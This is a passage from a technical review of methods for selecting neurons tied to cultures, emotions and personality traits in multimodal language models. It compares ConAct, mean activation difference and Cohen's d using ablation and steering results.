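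All selectors based on differences in firing probability are also biased towards moderately active neurons, because these neurons' measured firing probabilities vary more by chance. The standard error of a firing probability P measured over T independent tokens is about √(P(1 − P)/T), which is largest when a neuron fires on half of the tokens. With 20,000 tokens, it is 0.0035 for such a neuron and 0.0007 for one that fires on 1 per cent of them. In the cognitive-impairment study, Zhao and colleagues therefore compare ConAct's neurons with others in the same layers that have similar firing probabilities and average activations. Six of the eight sets of ConAct neurons they tested had a larger effect on the model's decisions than the matched neurons did.

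### Does high variance favour a margin?

In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues base their case for ConAct on how much neurons' firing probabilities vary across cultures. The standard deviation of a neuron's firing probability exceeds its mean for 12.27 per cent of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 9.57 per cent in Pangea-7B and 0.03 per cent (148 neurons) in LLaVA. They conclude that in the first two models a large difference from the mean may come from "high intrinsic variability" rather than specialisation, and argue that ConAct, which uses a margin, should be less sensitive to this. They predicted that ConAct would do better than the mean activation difference in those two models and pick much the same neurons in LLaVA.

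The count doesn't support this conclusion, because a specialised neuron should vary across cultures. For example, a neuron that fires for Ireland and for none of the other 24 cultures has a standard deviation 4.9 times its mean, so it belongs to the 12.27 per cent. Checking whether a difference is a fluke would require knowing how much the neuron varies from one question to the next within a culture.

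LLaVA's neurons have the highest average standard deviation across cultures, at 0.020, compared with 0.015 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.017 in Pangea-7B. Its share of 0.03 per cent must therefore come from higher means. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B have many neurons that hardly ever fire. Such neurons can vary a great deal relative to their mean and still be harmless. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand for one culture and never for the others has a difference in firing probability of at most 0.001, and the activity gate would remove it from a ranking by M.

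A better argument for the margin is that it favours neurons with a single isolated peak in any model, whatever the share of neurons with high relative variance. Suppose one neuron's firing probability varies randomly across 25 cultures, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, its highest value exceeds the mean of the others by about 0.10 but exceeds the runner-up by only about 0.02. Suppose a second neuron has the same firing probability on 24 cultures and a probability 0.08 higher on the remaining one, so both methods give it a score of 0.08. Comparing with the mean ranks the first neuron higher, while comparing with the runner-up ranks the second well above it.

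Zhao and colleagues' predictions were only partly right. As they expected, ConAct separated the cultures better than the mean activation difference did in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, and the two selectors were close in LLaVA. But they did not seem to pick similar neurons in LLaVA, where their lists differ markedly by layer. The three models also differ in many other ways, so ConAct's better results in two of them are weak evidence for the variance argument.

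### Neurons that related groups share

A second group with similar activity can make a margin small or negative. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 per cent of the tokens in questions about China, 58 per cent for Singapore (whose questions in CVQA were originally in Chinese) and 20 per cent for each of the other 23 cultures. Its ConAct score for China is only 0.02, and it can't appear on Singapore's list because it fires more often for China. Subtracting the average firing probability of the other cultures instead gives 0.38 for China and 0.36 for Singapore, so the neuron would rank high for both.

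ConAct therefore depends heavily on which groups are in the data. Without Singapore, the same neuron's score for China would rise from 0.02 to 0.40, while the comparison with the mean would rise only from 0.38 to 0.40. Pooling related groups beforehand, as Zhao and colleagues did with seven Spanish-speaking countries, keeps those groups from lowering each other's scores. If the countries were separate groups, a neuron that responds to all seven would have almost no margin.

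Shared neurons appear to be common, at least for languages. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same, probably because the languages share many characters. Their lists for seven languages have about 34,500 entries in total but only about 23,000 different neurons, so each neuron is on 1.5 lists on average. A rule that allows only one language per neuron would delete a third of the entries.

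ConAct suits someone who wants to change how a model handles China without affecting Singapore, because it is good at avoiding the neurons they share. The mean activation difference is the better choice for finding which neurons respond to Chinese content, since those include the shared ones.

### Dividing by the neuron's own spread

A difference of 0.2 is more impressive in a neuron that hardly varies than in one that swings between 0 and 10. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size in psychology and medicine, takes this into account by dividing the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation:

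d = (mean on target − mean on comparison) / √((σ_1² + σ_2²) / 2)

Here σ_1 and σ_2 are the neuron's standard deviations within the two sets of inputs, not its standard deviation across groups.

In the worked example, we can compare A with B and C combined, treating every token as a separate sample and negative activations as zero. This gives d values of 0.89 for neuron 1, 0.20 for neuron 2, 0 for neuron 3, 0.63 for neuron 4 and −1.23 for neuron 5. Without any activity gate, neuron 1 ranks first and neuron 2 drops to third, because neuron 2's few huge activations increase its standard deviation as well as its mean.

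Ranking by d, like ranking by the ratio of the difference to its standard error, can place tiny but consistent differences too high. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on the fifth of the Irish questions that are about sport, and 0 on all other questions. Its difference in means is 0.2 and its d is 0.71. Another neuron has a mean activation 0.01 higher on Irish questions than on others, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both sets. Its d is 1, so it ranks higher even though its difference in means is one twentieth the size.

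A t-test adds the number of samples to the same calculation. With N samples in each set,

t = d × √(N/2)

Ranking neurons by t gives the same order as ranking them by d, because N is the same for every neuron. Localizer studies of language models, which borrow their design from brain imaging, rank units this way by contrasting two kinds of input, such as sentences and lists of non-words. A cut-off for statistical significance is less useful than the ranking. With 1,000 samples per set, a d of just 0.1 gives a t of 2.2, which passes the usual 5 per cent test, so a large share of a model's neurons may count as significant.

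#### Personality traits in DPN-LE

Zheng and colleagues rank neurons by raw difference in means, as described earlier, but keep only those with a Cohen's d above 0.8 or below −0.8. For each of five personality traits, they gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 prompts describing someone high in the trait and 1,000 describing someone low in it, with a question after each description. They recorded every neuron's full product at the last token of the prompt.

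In practice, the requirement on d excludes few of the neurons with the largest raw differences. At layer 12 of LLaMA, between 21 and 41 per cent of all neurons exceed 0.8, depending on the trait. Among those with the largest raw differences, the requirement removed only 1 to 4 per cent in the two cases that Zheng and colleagues plot, which they chose as the noisiest. DPN-LE is therefore close to a plain ranking by difference in means, and its results are better evidence about that ranking than about Cohen's d.

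This many neurons may pass the threshold because the two sets of prompts contain different descriptions, and a neuron can respond to the wording of these descriptions. Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because, they said, the model's activation differences are generally weaker. Their own counts don't fit this explanation, since an average of 40 per cent of neurons in Qwen's layer 14 exceed 0.8, compared with 29 per cent in LLaMA's layer 12.

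DPN-LE changes LLaMA's apparent personality by adding a multiple of the difference in means to each selected activation. GPT-4o rated how strongly the answers expressed the trait, giving DPN-LE an average of 9.11 out of 10 and NPTI, an earlier method that selects neurons by differences in firing probability, 9.43. NPTI changes more than 20,000 neurons for each direction of a trait, while DPN-LE changes only about 700. NPTI also reduced the model's accuracy more on a set of school mathematics problems. From a baseline of 75.4 per cent, accuracy fell by 16.0 points when NPTI raised a trait and by 40.8 when it lowered one, compared with 10.3 and 5.1 points for DPN-LE.

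These figures make DPN-LE look better than it is, because the arithmetic tests used an intervention strength of 0.8, and in a separate test of different strengths the average personality score at 0.8 was 8.02, not 9.11. The methods also differ in how many neurons they change and how, so the comparison can't show whether a difference in means selects neurons better than a difference in firing probability. It can't show whether dividing by the spread helps either, because Zheng and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the strength of the intervention but not the way they selected neurons.

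#### Fear in FearCaut-Qwen

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Cohen's d as one of four selectors to find neurons tied to fear in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The inputs were 844 photographs, split equally between fear, happiness, sadness and neutral scenes. Cohen's d compared each emotion with the neutral scenes. The second selector took the difference between an emotion's mean activation and the mean over all photographs, and divided it by the overall standard deviation. The third compared how often a neuron was among the most active 1 per cent in its layer for one class with the average for the other classes. The fourth was an entropy score based on the full range of activation sizes.

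The four selectors picked almost entirely different neurons. Zhou compared each pair of lists using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was never above 0.03. For two lists of 256 neurons, an index of 0.03 would mean about 15 neurons in common.

Even the two selectors that divide a difference in means by a standard deviation disagreed this much, perhaps partly because they use different reference points. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on all three emotions and 0 on neutral scenes. For fear, its difference from neutral is 1, but its difference from the overall mean is only 0.25. Cohen's d would therefore favour neurons that respond to emotion in general, and the other selector would favour those that respond to fear in particular.

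Zhou merged the four rankings and kept 256 neurons for fear. With those neurons set to zero, the model recognised 9 fewer of the 70 fear photographs held out for the test, a drop of 12.9 percentage points, and the other classes were barely affected. The drop was larger than in any of 20 runs that repeated the whole selection with shuffled labels. But Zhou tested only the merged list, so the result can't be credited to Cohen's d.

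The same neurons had almost no effect when the model judged whether earthquake-damaged buildings were unsafe. The unaltered model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings, and it flagged 11 whether Zhou zeroed or doubled the fear neurons. Zhou then took the difference between the mean residual streams for fear and neutral photographs and added half of it to the residual stream at three layers. The model flagged 28 of the 37, along with 10 buildings that were not unsafe. This vector is also a difference in means, without dividing by the spread, but it covers every coordinate instead of a selected few.

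#### Penalising variation too heavily

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* includes a related test of how much a selector should penalise variation. The method calculates a ConAct score for each neuron in each of eight languages, standardises the scores within each language, and ranks neurons by

average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

Interventions on the selected neurons worked best when λ was small. Their effects fell sharply once λ exceeded about 1, and by λ = 3 they were close to the effects of intervening on random neurons in all four models. The paper's explanation is that high-scoring neurons also tend to vary more between languages, so a heavy penalty leaves neurons that are uniformly weak. A ranking by Cohen's d alone could fail in the same way, although it penalizes variation between individual inputs rather than between languages.

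### Which selector do recent studies use?

Three studies from August to October 2026 use ConAct by default and keep the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. They are the multilingual study, the cognitive-impairment study and *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which looks for neurons tied to emotions in voices and in photographs of faces. The multilingual study explains that it chose ConAct because interventions on ConAct's neurons had consistently stronger effects than those on neurons chosen by LAP, LAPE or the mean activation difference.

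All three have the same first author as the study that introduced ConAct, so they show one research group's preference rather than the field's. Zhou's separate work, published in October 2026, did not include a margin among the four selectors. The experiments behind the preference for ConAct probably compared it only with the firing-probability version of the mean activation difference.

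## What happens when the selected neurons are switched off or amplified?

If the neurons selected for Ireland matter specifically to Irish questions, switching them off should make the model get more questions about Ireland wrong, but few more about anywhere else. Neurons chosen by the mean activation difference mostly pass this test on questions about culture and on recordings of emotional speech. They do less well when the model has to produce emotional speech.

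### The self-cross test

With 25 cultures, a selector produces 25 lists of neurons. Researchers zero one list at a time and run the model on the test questions for every culture, which gives 625 changes in accuracy relative to the unaltered model. In 25 of these the list and the questions belong to the same culture, and their average is the self effect. The average of the other 600 is the cross effect. Then

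self-cross gap = self effect − cross effect

A strongly negative gap means that deactivating the neurons mainly harms performance on the group they were selected for. With steering, the gap should be positive.

The self effect alone can mislead. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons that LAPE, the entropy method, chose for a culture in LLaVA, accuracy fell by 4.43 points on that culture and by 4.44 on the others, so the damage was not specific to that culture. Subtracting the effect on other cultures also helps account for cultures whose accuracy drops easily, because every culture contributes to both averages and such a culture makes both worse.

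Zeroing 5,300 neurons might do harm whichever ones they are, so the test also needs a random set of the same size to show how much damage comes from the number alone. If a selector's cross effect is much worse than the random result, the neurons it selected matter to the other groups too. One random set can be unusually harmful or harmless, so Zhao and colleagues averaged over five in the emotion study, though they used only one in the culture study.

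### Questions about culture

In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues tested the selected neurons on the held-out half of the CVQA questions, including those the unaltered model got wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of answers that changed at all, which they call the flip rate. MAD stands for mean activation difference.

| Model | Selector | Self effect | Cross effect | Gap | Flip rate, own culture (%) | Flip rate, others (%) |
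|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MAD | −4.64 | −1.31 | −3.33 | 12.03 | 5.96 |
| | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.88 | 12.61 | 4.25 |
| | LAP | +0.96 | +1.07 | −0.08 | 17.05 | 17.21 |
| | LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | 4.64 | 4.12 |
| Pangea-7B | MAD | −4.20 | −1.34 | −2.86 | 13.55 | 8.80 |
| | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | −3.61 | 12.99 | 7.34 |
| | LAP | +1.00 | +0.89 | +0.11 | 24.10 | 23.82 |
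| | LAPE | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 6.52 | 6.18 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | MAD | −1.46 | −0.53 | −0.93 | 7.74 | 6.56 |
| | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.76 | 9.58 | 7.63 |
| | LAP | −2.50 | −2.74 | +0.24 | 17.82 | 17.74 |
| | LAPE | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | 11.44 | 11.28 |

The random set lowered accuracy by 0.19 points in Qwen and 0.50 in LLaVA. The published figure for Pangea is 1.02 without a sign, so it could be a gain or a loss. The random set's flip rates were 4.66 per cent for Qwen, 6.45 per cent for Pangea and 7.01 per cent for LLaVA.

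In Qwen and Pangea, the neurons chosen by the mean activation difference clearly matter more to their own culture than to others. They also matter somewhat to other cultures, since in Qwen their effect on those cultures is about seven times that of random neurons. In LLaVA, the selected neurons have little more effect than random ones. ConAct has a larger accuracy gap than the mean activation difference in Qwen and Pangea and a smaller one in LLaVA, although its gap in flip rates is larger in all three models.

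LAP's neurons affect more of Qwen's answers than the change in accuracy would indicate. Switching them off changed one answer in six, yet accuracy rose by about a point because slightly more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that removing misleading features can work like pruning.

The models generally still answered in the required format after deactivation, so garbled output does not fully explain the losses in accuracy. The losses were also modest. Qwen's median accuracy was about 60 per cent, and guessing would give 25, so losing 4.64 points removed roughly an eighth of its margin over guessing. Most of what the model uses to answer these questions therefore lies outside the selected 1 per cent of neurons, or can work without them.

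### How many answers is that?

Apart from the three pooled groups, each culture has between 100 and 203 test questions. A drop of 4 to 5 points therefore means four or five fewer correct answers for the cultures with the fewest questions and eight to ten fewer for those with the most.

A culture has 133 test questions on average, so a drop of 4.64 points is about six answers. At Qwen's flip rate, about 16 answers would change, so the model might lose 11 correct answers and gain 5. The standard error of the net loss is then about four answers, or 3 points, and somewhat less if some wrong answers change to other wrong answers. The drop is only about one and a half standard errors from zero, which is too little to show that any one culture has neurons of its own.

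This scatter appears when the data is divided more finely. Zhao and colleagues split the Indian questions by language and used ConAct to select neurons for each. Switching off the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4 points, or four answers out of 101. Among the Spanish-speaking countries, accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Chile and 2.3 for Uruguay. With samples this small, we can't tell whether Mexico has more distinct neurons than Uruguay.

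The average over all 25 cultures is much more reliable. If the questions are independent and each culture counts equally, the standard error of Qwen's self effect is about 0.6 points, so an effect of −4.64 is very unlikely to be due to chance. LLaVA's gap of −0.93 is borderline, at about two standard errors from zero.

ConAct's lead over the mean activation difference is less certain. Its gap is 1.55 points larger in Qwen (just under two standard errors) and 0.75 points larger in Pangea (less than one), assuming the two selectors' errors are independent. Some of the error should cancel because both selectors are tested on the same questions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. But the standard errors account only for the choice of test questions, and a different division of CVQA would also change which neurons each selector picks.

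Part of ConAct's lead may come from the absolute value in the later formula for the mean activation difference, which allows the selection of neurons that are unusually inactive on the target culture. None of these studies tests a signed difference in firing probability, which would exclude those neurons.

### Recognising emotions in speech

The effects are about three times as large in the emotion study, although Zhao and colleagues switched off only the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. The models were given a recording and chose one of five emotions, listed in random order. The tests used 200 recordings per emotion from IEMOCAP, 200 from MELD and 500 from MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech. The table shows averages over all three collections.

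| Model | MAD self effect | MAD cross effect | MAD gap | ConAct gap | LAP gap | LAPE gap | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.09 | +0.19 | −13.28 | −15.25 | −0.29 | +1.00 | +0.32 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.63 | −1.27 | −12.36 | −12.09 | +0.83 | +0.10 | −0.51 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −15.17 | −1.96 | −13.21 | −15.33 | +0.68 | −4.61 | −0.13 |

A loss of 13 points is 26 recordings out of 200, and there is some loss in every combination of model and collection. The gap for the mean activation difference ranges from −8.83 (Qwen on MSP-Podcast) to −18.23 (Qwen on MELD), so the selected neurons almost certainly affect the answers.

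The LAP results again show why the cross effect matters. In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the neurons LAP selected lowered accuracy on every emotion by about 35 points. This took the model from 54 per cent accuracy to about 19, no better than guessing among five options. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.13 points.

For Audio Flamingo 3 on IEMOCAP, the published cross effect of −0.65 for the mean activation difference needs correcting because it doesn't fit the gap of −12.72 beside it. The cross effects printed in this setting for LAPE, the mean activation difference and ConAct are identical to those for Qwen on MSP-Podcast, so someone probably copied them by mistake. Calculating the cross effect from either the gap or the average gives −1.88, so the averages in the table above should be right.

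The comparison with ConAct is closer than the averages suggest. The mean activation difference had the larger self effect in six of the nine combinations of model and collection, and the larger gap in three. ConAct's advantage comes from its cross effect, which is positive in all nine, meaning that switching off its neurons for one emotion made the models slightly better at recognising the others.

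This improvement may come from the way the test works. A model that answers "sad" less often will miss more sad recordings, but it will also stop labelling some angry recordings as sad and get a few of them right. The self effect could have the same cause, since a model that could still recognise sadness but answered "sad" less often would also lose accuracy on sad recordings. Reporting how often the model chose each emotion, right or wrong, would help distinguish this from a real loss of recognition. The culture test largely avoids the problem because each question has its own answer options, and no option simply means "Irish".

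Amplifying the same neurons had the opposite effect, as expected, but the effect was much smaller. With the neurons chosen by the mean activation difference, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 2.48 points in Qwen, 2.25 in Kimi-Audio and 2.97 in Audio Flamingo 3. The gaps were 2.73, 2.91 and 3.33 points, compared with 3.33, 2.78 and 4.07 for ConAct. Accuracy on the target emotion rose in all nine combinations, though by only 0.9 points for Qwen on IEMOCAP, or 9 recordings out of 1,000.

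These gains require someone to tell the system which emotion to amplify, so they don't help it recognise an unknown emotion. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of steering without knowing the emotion. The first amplified the neurons for the model's own initial answer, the second weighted each emotion's neurons by how active they were, and the third amplified every emotion's neurons at once. The third improved Audio Flamingo 3 by 1.0 point but made Kimi-Audio 3.2 points worse. Sets of neurons that work separately may interfere with one another when amplified together.

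### Producing emotional speech

In the speech-generation study, Zhao and colleagues gave models a neutral recording and asked them to repeat the sentence in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. They selected neurons using only the attempts that had the right emotion and nearly the right words. They then doubled the selected neurons' gate activations (α = 1) and measured how often the output had the requested emotion.

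Two other models judged the emotion, emotion2vec+large, which is a classifier of emotional speech, and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which is a general model that understands audio. Their results often differed. Before any steering, emotion2vec+large detected the requested emotion in 25 per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's outputs, while Qwen3-Omni-30B detected it in 12 per cent. The table gives the change in this share for each judge, in that order and in percentage points. It also gives the change in word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the original.

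| Model | Selector | Self effect | Cross effect | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MAD | +2.62 / +2.82 | +0.81 / +0.05 | +5.22 |
| | ConAct | +4.27 / +3.60 | +0.34 / −0.05 | +10.65 |
| | Random | +0.52 / +0.01 | n/a | +3.54 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | MAD | −0.22 / +0.33 | −0.17 / +0.16 | −0.11 |
| | ConAct | −0.20 / +0.40 | −0.08 / +0.09 | 0.00 |
| | Random | −0.05 / +0.14 | n/a | +0.19 |
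| Kimi-Audio | MAD | −0.90 / +1.17 | −0.02 / +1.15 | +1.87 |
| | ConAct | +1.19 / +7.65 | −0.19 / +0.96 | +1.92 |
| | Random | −0.76 / −0.12 | n/a | +0.90 |

Only the results for Qwen support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the mean activation difference is, along with ConAct, one of the best selectors they tried. In MiniCPM-o, the neurons it selects have effects too small to distinguish from those of random neurons. In Kimi-Audio, one judge found fewer matches after steering, and the other found the same improvement whether the steered neurons belonged to the requested emotion or to a different one.

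People could hear ConAct's effect in Qwen. Twenty listeners compared 100 pairs of outputs, one with steering and one without, and chose the steered version as the better match for the emotion 62 per cent of the time and the unsteered version 27 per cent. No listening test covered neurons chosen by the mean activation difference. Switching off ConAct's neurons made the requested emotion less likely.

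The effect of steering also depends on where in the model it is applied. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has a separate module that turns the language model's output into sound. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the selection and steering in that module, none of the selectors had a consistent effect. The self effect for the mean activation difference was −0.68 points according to one judge and +0.08 according to the other.

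### Data, number of neurons and strength

In the two emotion studies, Zhao and colleagues also varied the settings, but only with ConAct's neurons. The general patterns probably hold for neurons selected by the mean activation difference, though the best settings may differ.

Selecting neurons for speech generation took relatively few examples. Neurons selected from 10 successful attempts per emotion had weak and inconsistent effects in Qwen. With 20 or 50 attempts, each emotion's neurons clearly affected that emotion most. Using 100 did not strengthen the effect on the target emotion much, but it reduced the effects on other emotions. This is consistent with the recognition study, where a small pool of recordings worked about as well as hundreds.

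In both studies, selecting a larger share of neurons strengthened the effect on their own group but caused more damage or spillover elsewhere. In speech generation, the top 0.1 per cent had little effect, and the effect grew at 0.3 and 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, amplifying the "happy" neurons increased the success rate for sad speech by 4.4 points. Both studies settled on 0.5 per cent. In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues used 1 per cent throughout, so some of the effect on other groups may come from selecting too many neurons.

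Increasing the strength of amplification has the clearest drawback. The next table shows the results for Qwen as Zhao and colleagues amplified ConAct's neurons more strongly, with the two judges in the same order as before. The unsteered model's word error rate was 19 per cent.

| α | Selected activations multiplied by | Self effect | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.78 / +0.37 | 19.33 |
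| 0.5 | 1.5 | +2.00 / +1.13 | 20.67 |
| 1.0 | 2 | +4.27 / +3.60 | 29.65 |
| 2.0 | 3 | +8.89 / +20.67 | 203.65 |

At the highest strength, the output contains about two errors for every word of the original, so the model is no longer repeating the sentence. The output still scores best on emotion and sounds almost as natural as before, with a predicted naturalness rating of 3.91 out of 5, down from 4.00. Someone who measured only emotion would therefore choose the worst setting. The self-cross gap doesn't reveal the problem either, since it rose to 9.02 and 20.64 points at this strength.

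### Do the neurons work on other data?

A list of neurons that works only on the collection it came from may reflect the recording conditions or the speakers. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used ConAct to select neurons on one emotion collection and switched them off on another, covering all six ordered pairs of the three collections. In Qwen, switching off the neurons for an emotion usually still harmed recognition of that emotion the most, but the size of the effect varied between pairs. The neurons for "neutral" transferred worst, perhaps because a model labels speech neutral when it finds no sign of another emotion.

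Steering speech generation had similarly mixed results on new speakers. It still worked for anger and, less strongly, for surprise, but its effect was noticeably weaker for sadness and disappeared for happiness.

The exact neurons seem to matter less than these tests might suggest. Zhao and colleagues also selected neurons using attempts that human listeners, instead of an automatic judge, had marked as successful. On average, the two lists for an emotion shared only about a fifth of their neurons, though the neurons came from similar layers. Steering with the human-based list still gave gains of 3.15 and 2.92 points, not far below the original list's 4.27 and 3.60. Because quite different sets of neurons can have similar effects, it is hard to call any particular neuron "the" neuron for happiness.

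### Is there evidence for the version that uses strength?

The speech-generation results come from firing probabilities, and the culture and emotion results probably do too. If so, none of the three studies tests the October 2025 formula.

Evidence about strength has to come from related scores. DPN-LE, the method for steering personality traits, uses one, but its tests did not isolate the effect of the selector. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which is mainly about choosing training text that resembles a target task, includes a more striking experiment.

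The paper ranks neurons by an "impact score". It treats each column of a weight matrix as a neuron and asks how much the matrix's output would change if that column were zero. For the matrix that produces the ungated branch of the MLP, W_v in the notation used here, only one coordinate of the output would change, so the score reduces to

impact = |v_n|

A neuron's impact is the absolute value of v_n, the number that the gate activation g_n multiplies. It doesn't depend on g_n, so if v_n is −3 and g_n is zero, the neuron has an impact of 3 but adds nothing to the residual stream.

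Average impact correlates with neurons' effect on the model's output, although it does not measure that effect, despite its name. When the researchers grouped neurons by their rank within each layer and switched off one group at a time, the correlation between average impact and the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) was 0.71. Switching off the top 0.8 per cent changed the loss 159 times as much as switching off neurons in the middle of the ranking.

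The experiment with the method closest to the mean activation difference used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and HellaSwag, a benchmark where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The researchers averaged each neuron's impact separately over 10,000 HellaSwag examples and 10,000 random inputs, then switched off the 28 neurons with the largest difference. For comparison, they switched off 28 neurons with high average impact and 28 random ones, one from each of the model's 28 layers. (The results table has 25 in its heading, but the description of the experiment gives 28.) They measured accuracy on six benchmarks, and the table shows the changes in percentage points.

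| How the 28 neurons were chosen | Average of all six | HellaSwag | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean impact | −17.8 | −14.0 | −18.6 |
| High mean impact | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Random | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Switching off the 28 neurons lowered average accuracy from 60.6 to 42.8 per cent. That is about three quarters of the 23.5-point drop the researchers got by switching off 560 high-impact neurons, 20 in each layer. This is good evidence that a difference in mean size can find important neurons that a high mean misses. A neuron whose value is large on every input may contribute little of use to the model, or its gate may be nearly closed.

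But the result fails the self-cross test. The score fell by 14.0 points on HellaSwag, the task the neurons were chosen for, and by an average of 18.6 points on the other five benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it fell from 36.3 per cent to 2.0 per cent. With HellaSwag as the target group, the gap is +4.6 points, whereas specialised neurons should give a negative gap.

This may be because the researchers contrasted HellaSwag with random inputs rather than with the other benchmarks, so a neuron could score high by responding to something that all six tasks share. Contrasting HellaSwag with the other five would have removed many such neurons. Repeating this with each benchmark as the target would give a table comparing how neurons selected by activation strength affect their own benchmark and the others.

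## Does a high score show that a neuron causes the behaviour?

A high mean activation difference can't show on its own that a neuron causes the behaviour, because the calculation doesn't use the model's output. Deactivating neurons adds causal evidence, but the test switches off thousands of them together and uses questions from the same benchmark as the scores. A neuron can score high for Ireland, and belong to a set that passes the self-cross test, without contributing specifically to the model's answers about Irish culture.

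### Groups that differ in more than the label

Questions about two countries can also differ in topic, length and style of photograph. Suppose half of the Irish questions and a tenth of the questions in every other group are about sport. Suppose also that a neuron has a mean positive activation of 0.4 on sport questions and zero on the rest. If all questions are equally long, its score for Ireland is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, although it responds only to sport.

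Switching the neurons off doesn't reveal the mistake. If switching off a set of such neurons lowers the model's accuracy on sport questions by 10 points, accuracy falls by 5 points for Ireland and 1 point for the other groups. That gives a self-cross gap of −4, slightly larger than the one for Qwen in the culture study. Testing on held-out questions doesn't reveal the mistake either, because sport is just as common in the held-out half.

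In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues removed one such confound, the language of the question, by using English translations throughout, but others may remain. For example, switching off the neurons for Egypt noticeably affected answers to the Ethiopian Oromo questions, and they link this effect to geography. Similar landscapes or buildings in the photographs could also explain it, as could chance, since that group had only 107 test questions.

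The best remedy is to match the inputs so that they differ only in the property of interest. Arora and colleagues studied verb agreement with 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) looked for neurons tied to four tasks, such as answering questions about a picture or captioning it. It used the same 12,000 photographs for every task and changed only the instruction, so differences between photographs can't explain the results. Photographs from different cultures can't be paired exactly, because changing the country also changes the photograph. The closest substitute is to match the groups on topic, length and type of picture.

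Researchers can also select neurons on unmatched text and test them on matched text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects language neurons using Wikipedia articles, whose topics vary by language, and tests them partly on FLORES+, which has the same sentences in every language. Overwriting the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's loss by 1.47 on other English Wikipedia text and by 1.87 on the English FLORES+ sentences, where a difference in topic can't explain the increase.

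Shuffling the labels, as Zhao and colleagues did in the cognitive-impairment study, shows how high the top scores get by chance. But a full shuffle also spreads the sport questions evenly over the groups, so the sport neuron scores about zero and its real score of 0.16 looks unusually high. Shuffling labels only among questions on the same topic avoids this. Ireland keeps its share of sport questions, the neuron scores about 0.16 in every shuffle, and its real score is no longer unusual. This method corrects only for differences that someone has thought of and recorded. Zhao and colleagues report neither kind of shuffle in the culture study.

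Sport is part of a culture, so a user of the method could reasonably defend selecting a neuron that responds to hurling, but that argument doesn't apply to a neuron that responds to long questions or dark photographs.

### Active neurons with little effect

A neuron may respond strongly to a group and still barely affect the answer. Methods that use gradients take this into account. Arora and colleagues multiply the difference in a neuron's full product between matched inputs by its gradient. This would give the same ranking as the difference in means if every neuron had the same gradient, but gradients vary. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 0.4 and its gradient is 0.01, while another's differs by 0.05 and its gradient is 2. Their scores are 0.004 and 0.1, so the second neuron scores 25 times as high, even though its activation differs by only an eighth as much.

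Arora and colleagues calculate the gradient with a method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. The 200 or so neurons that were enough to preserve the model's choice of verb form were also necessary for it. When they set those neurons to their average values and left the rest unchanged, the model lost nearly all of its preference for the right form. But they did not test a ranking by activation alone.

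Wang and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their own method, HONES, first finds the attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) that matter most for a task. It then measures how far each neuron's output pushes the model towards the correct answer, disrupts those heads, and measures how much of the push disappears. The neurons that lose the most push rank highest.

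They switched off the top 1 per cent of neurons in each ranking. The table shows how far performance fell, as a percentage of the original. The last two columns are averages over question answering, captioning and retrieval (matching pictures to text).

| How the neurons were chosen | Questions, LLaVA | Questions, Qwen | Three tasks, LLaVA | Three tasks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3 | 36.5 | 18.2 | 22.2 |
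| QRNCA, a gradient method | 20.8 | 24.5 | n/a | n/a |
| Mean activation | 6.8 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Firing probability | 11.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Entropy of firing probabilities | 3.2 | −2.4 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| HONES without the attention heads | 10.2 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Random | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

These averages exclude the fourth task, reading text in pictures, because its published figures look wrong. Each of the three activation-based rankings has exactly the same result for both models (for example, 15.50 for mean activation), so someone probably copied one model's figures into the other's columns.

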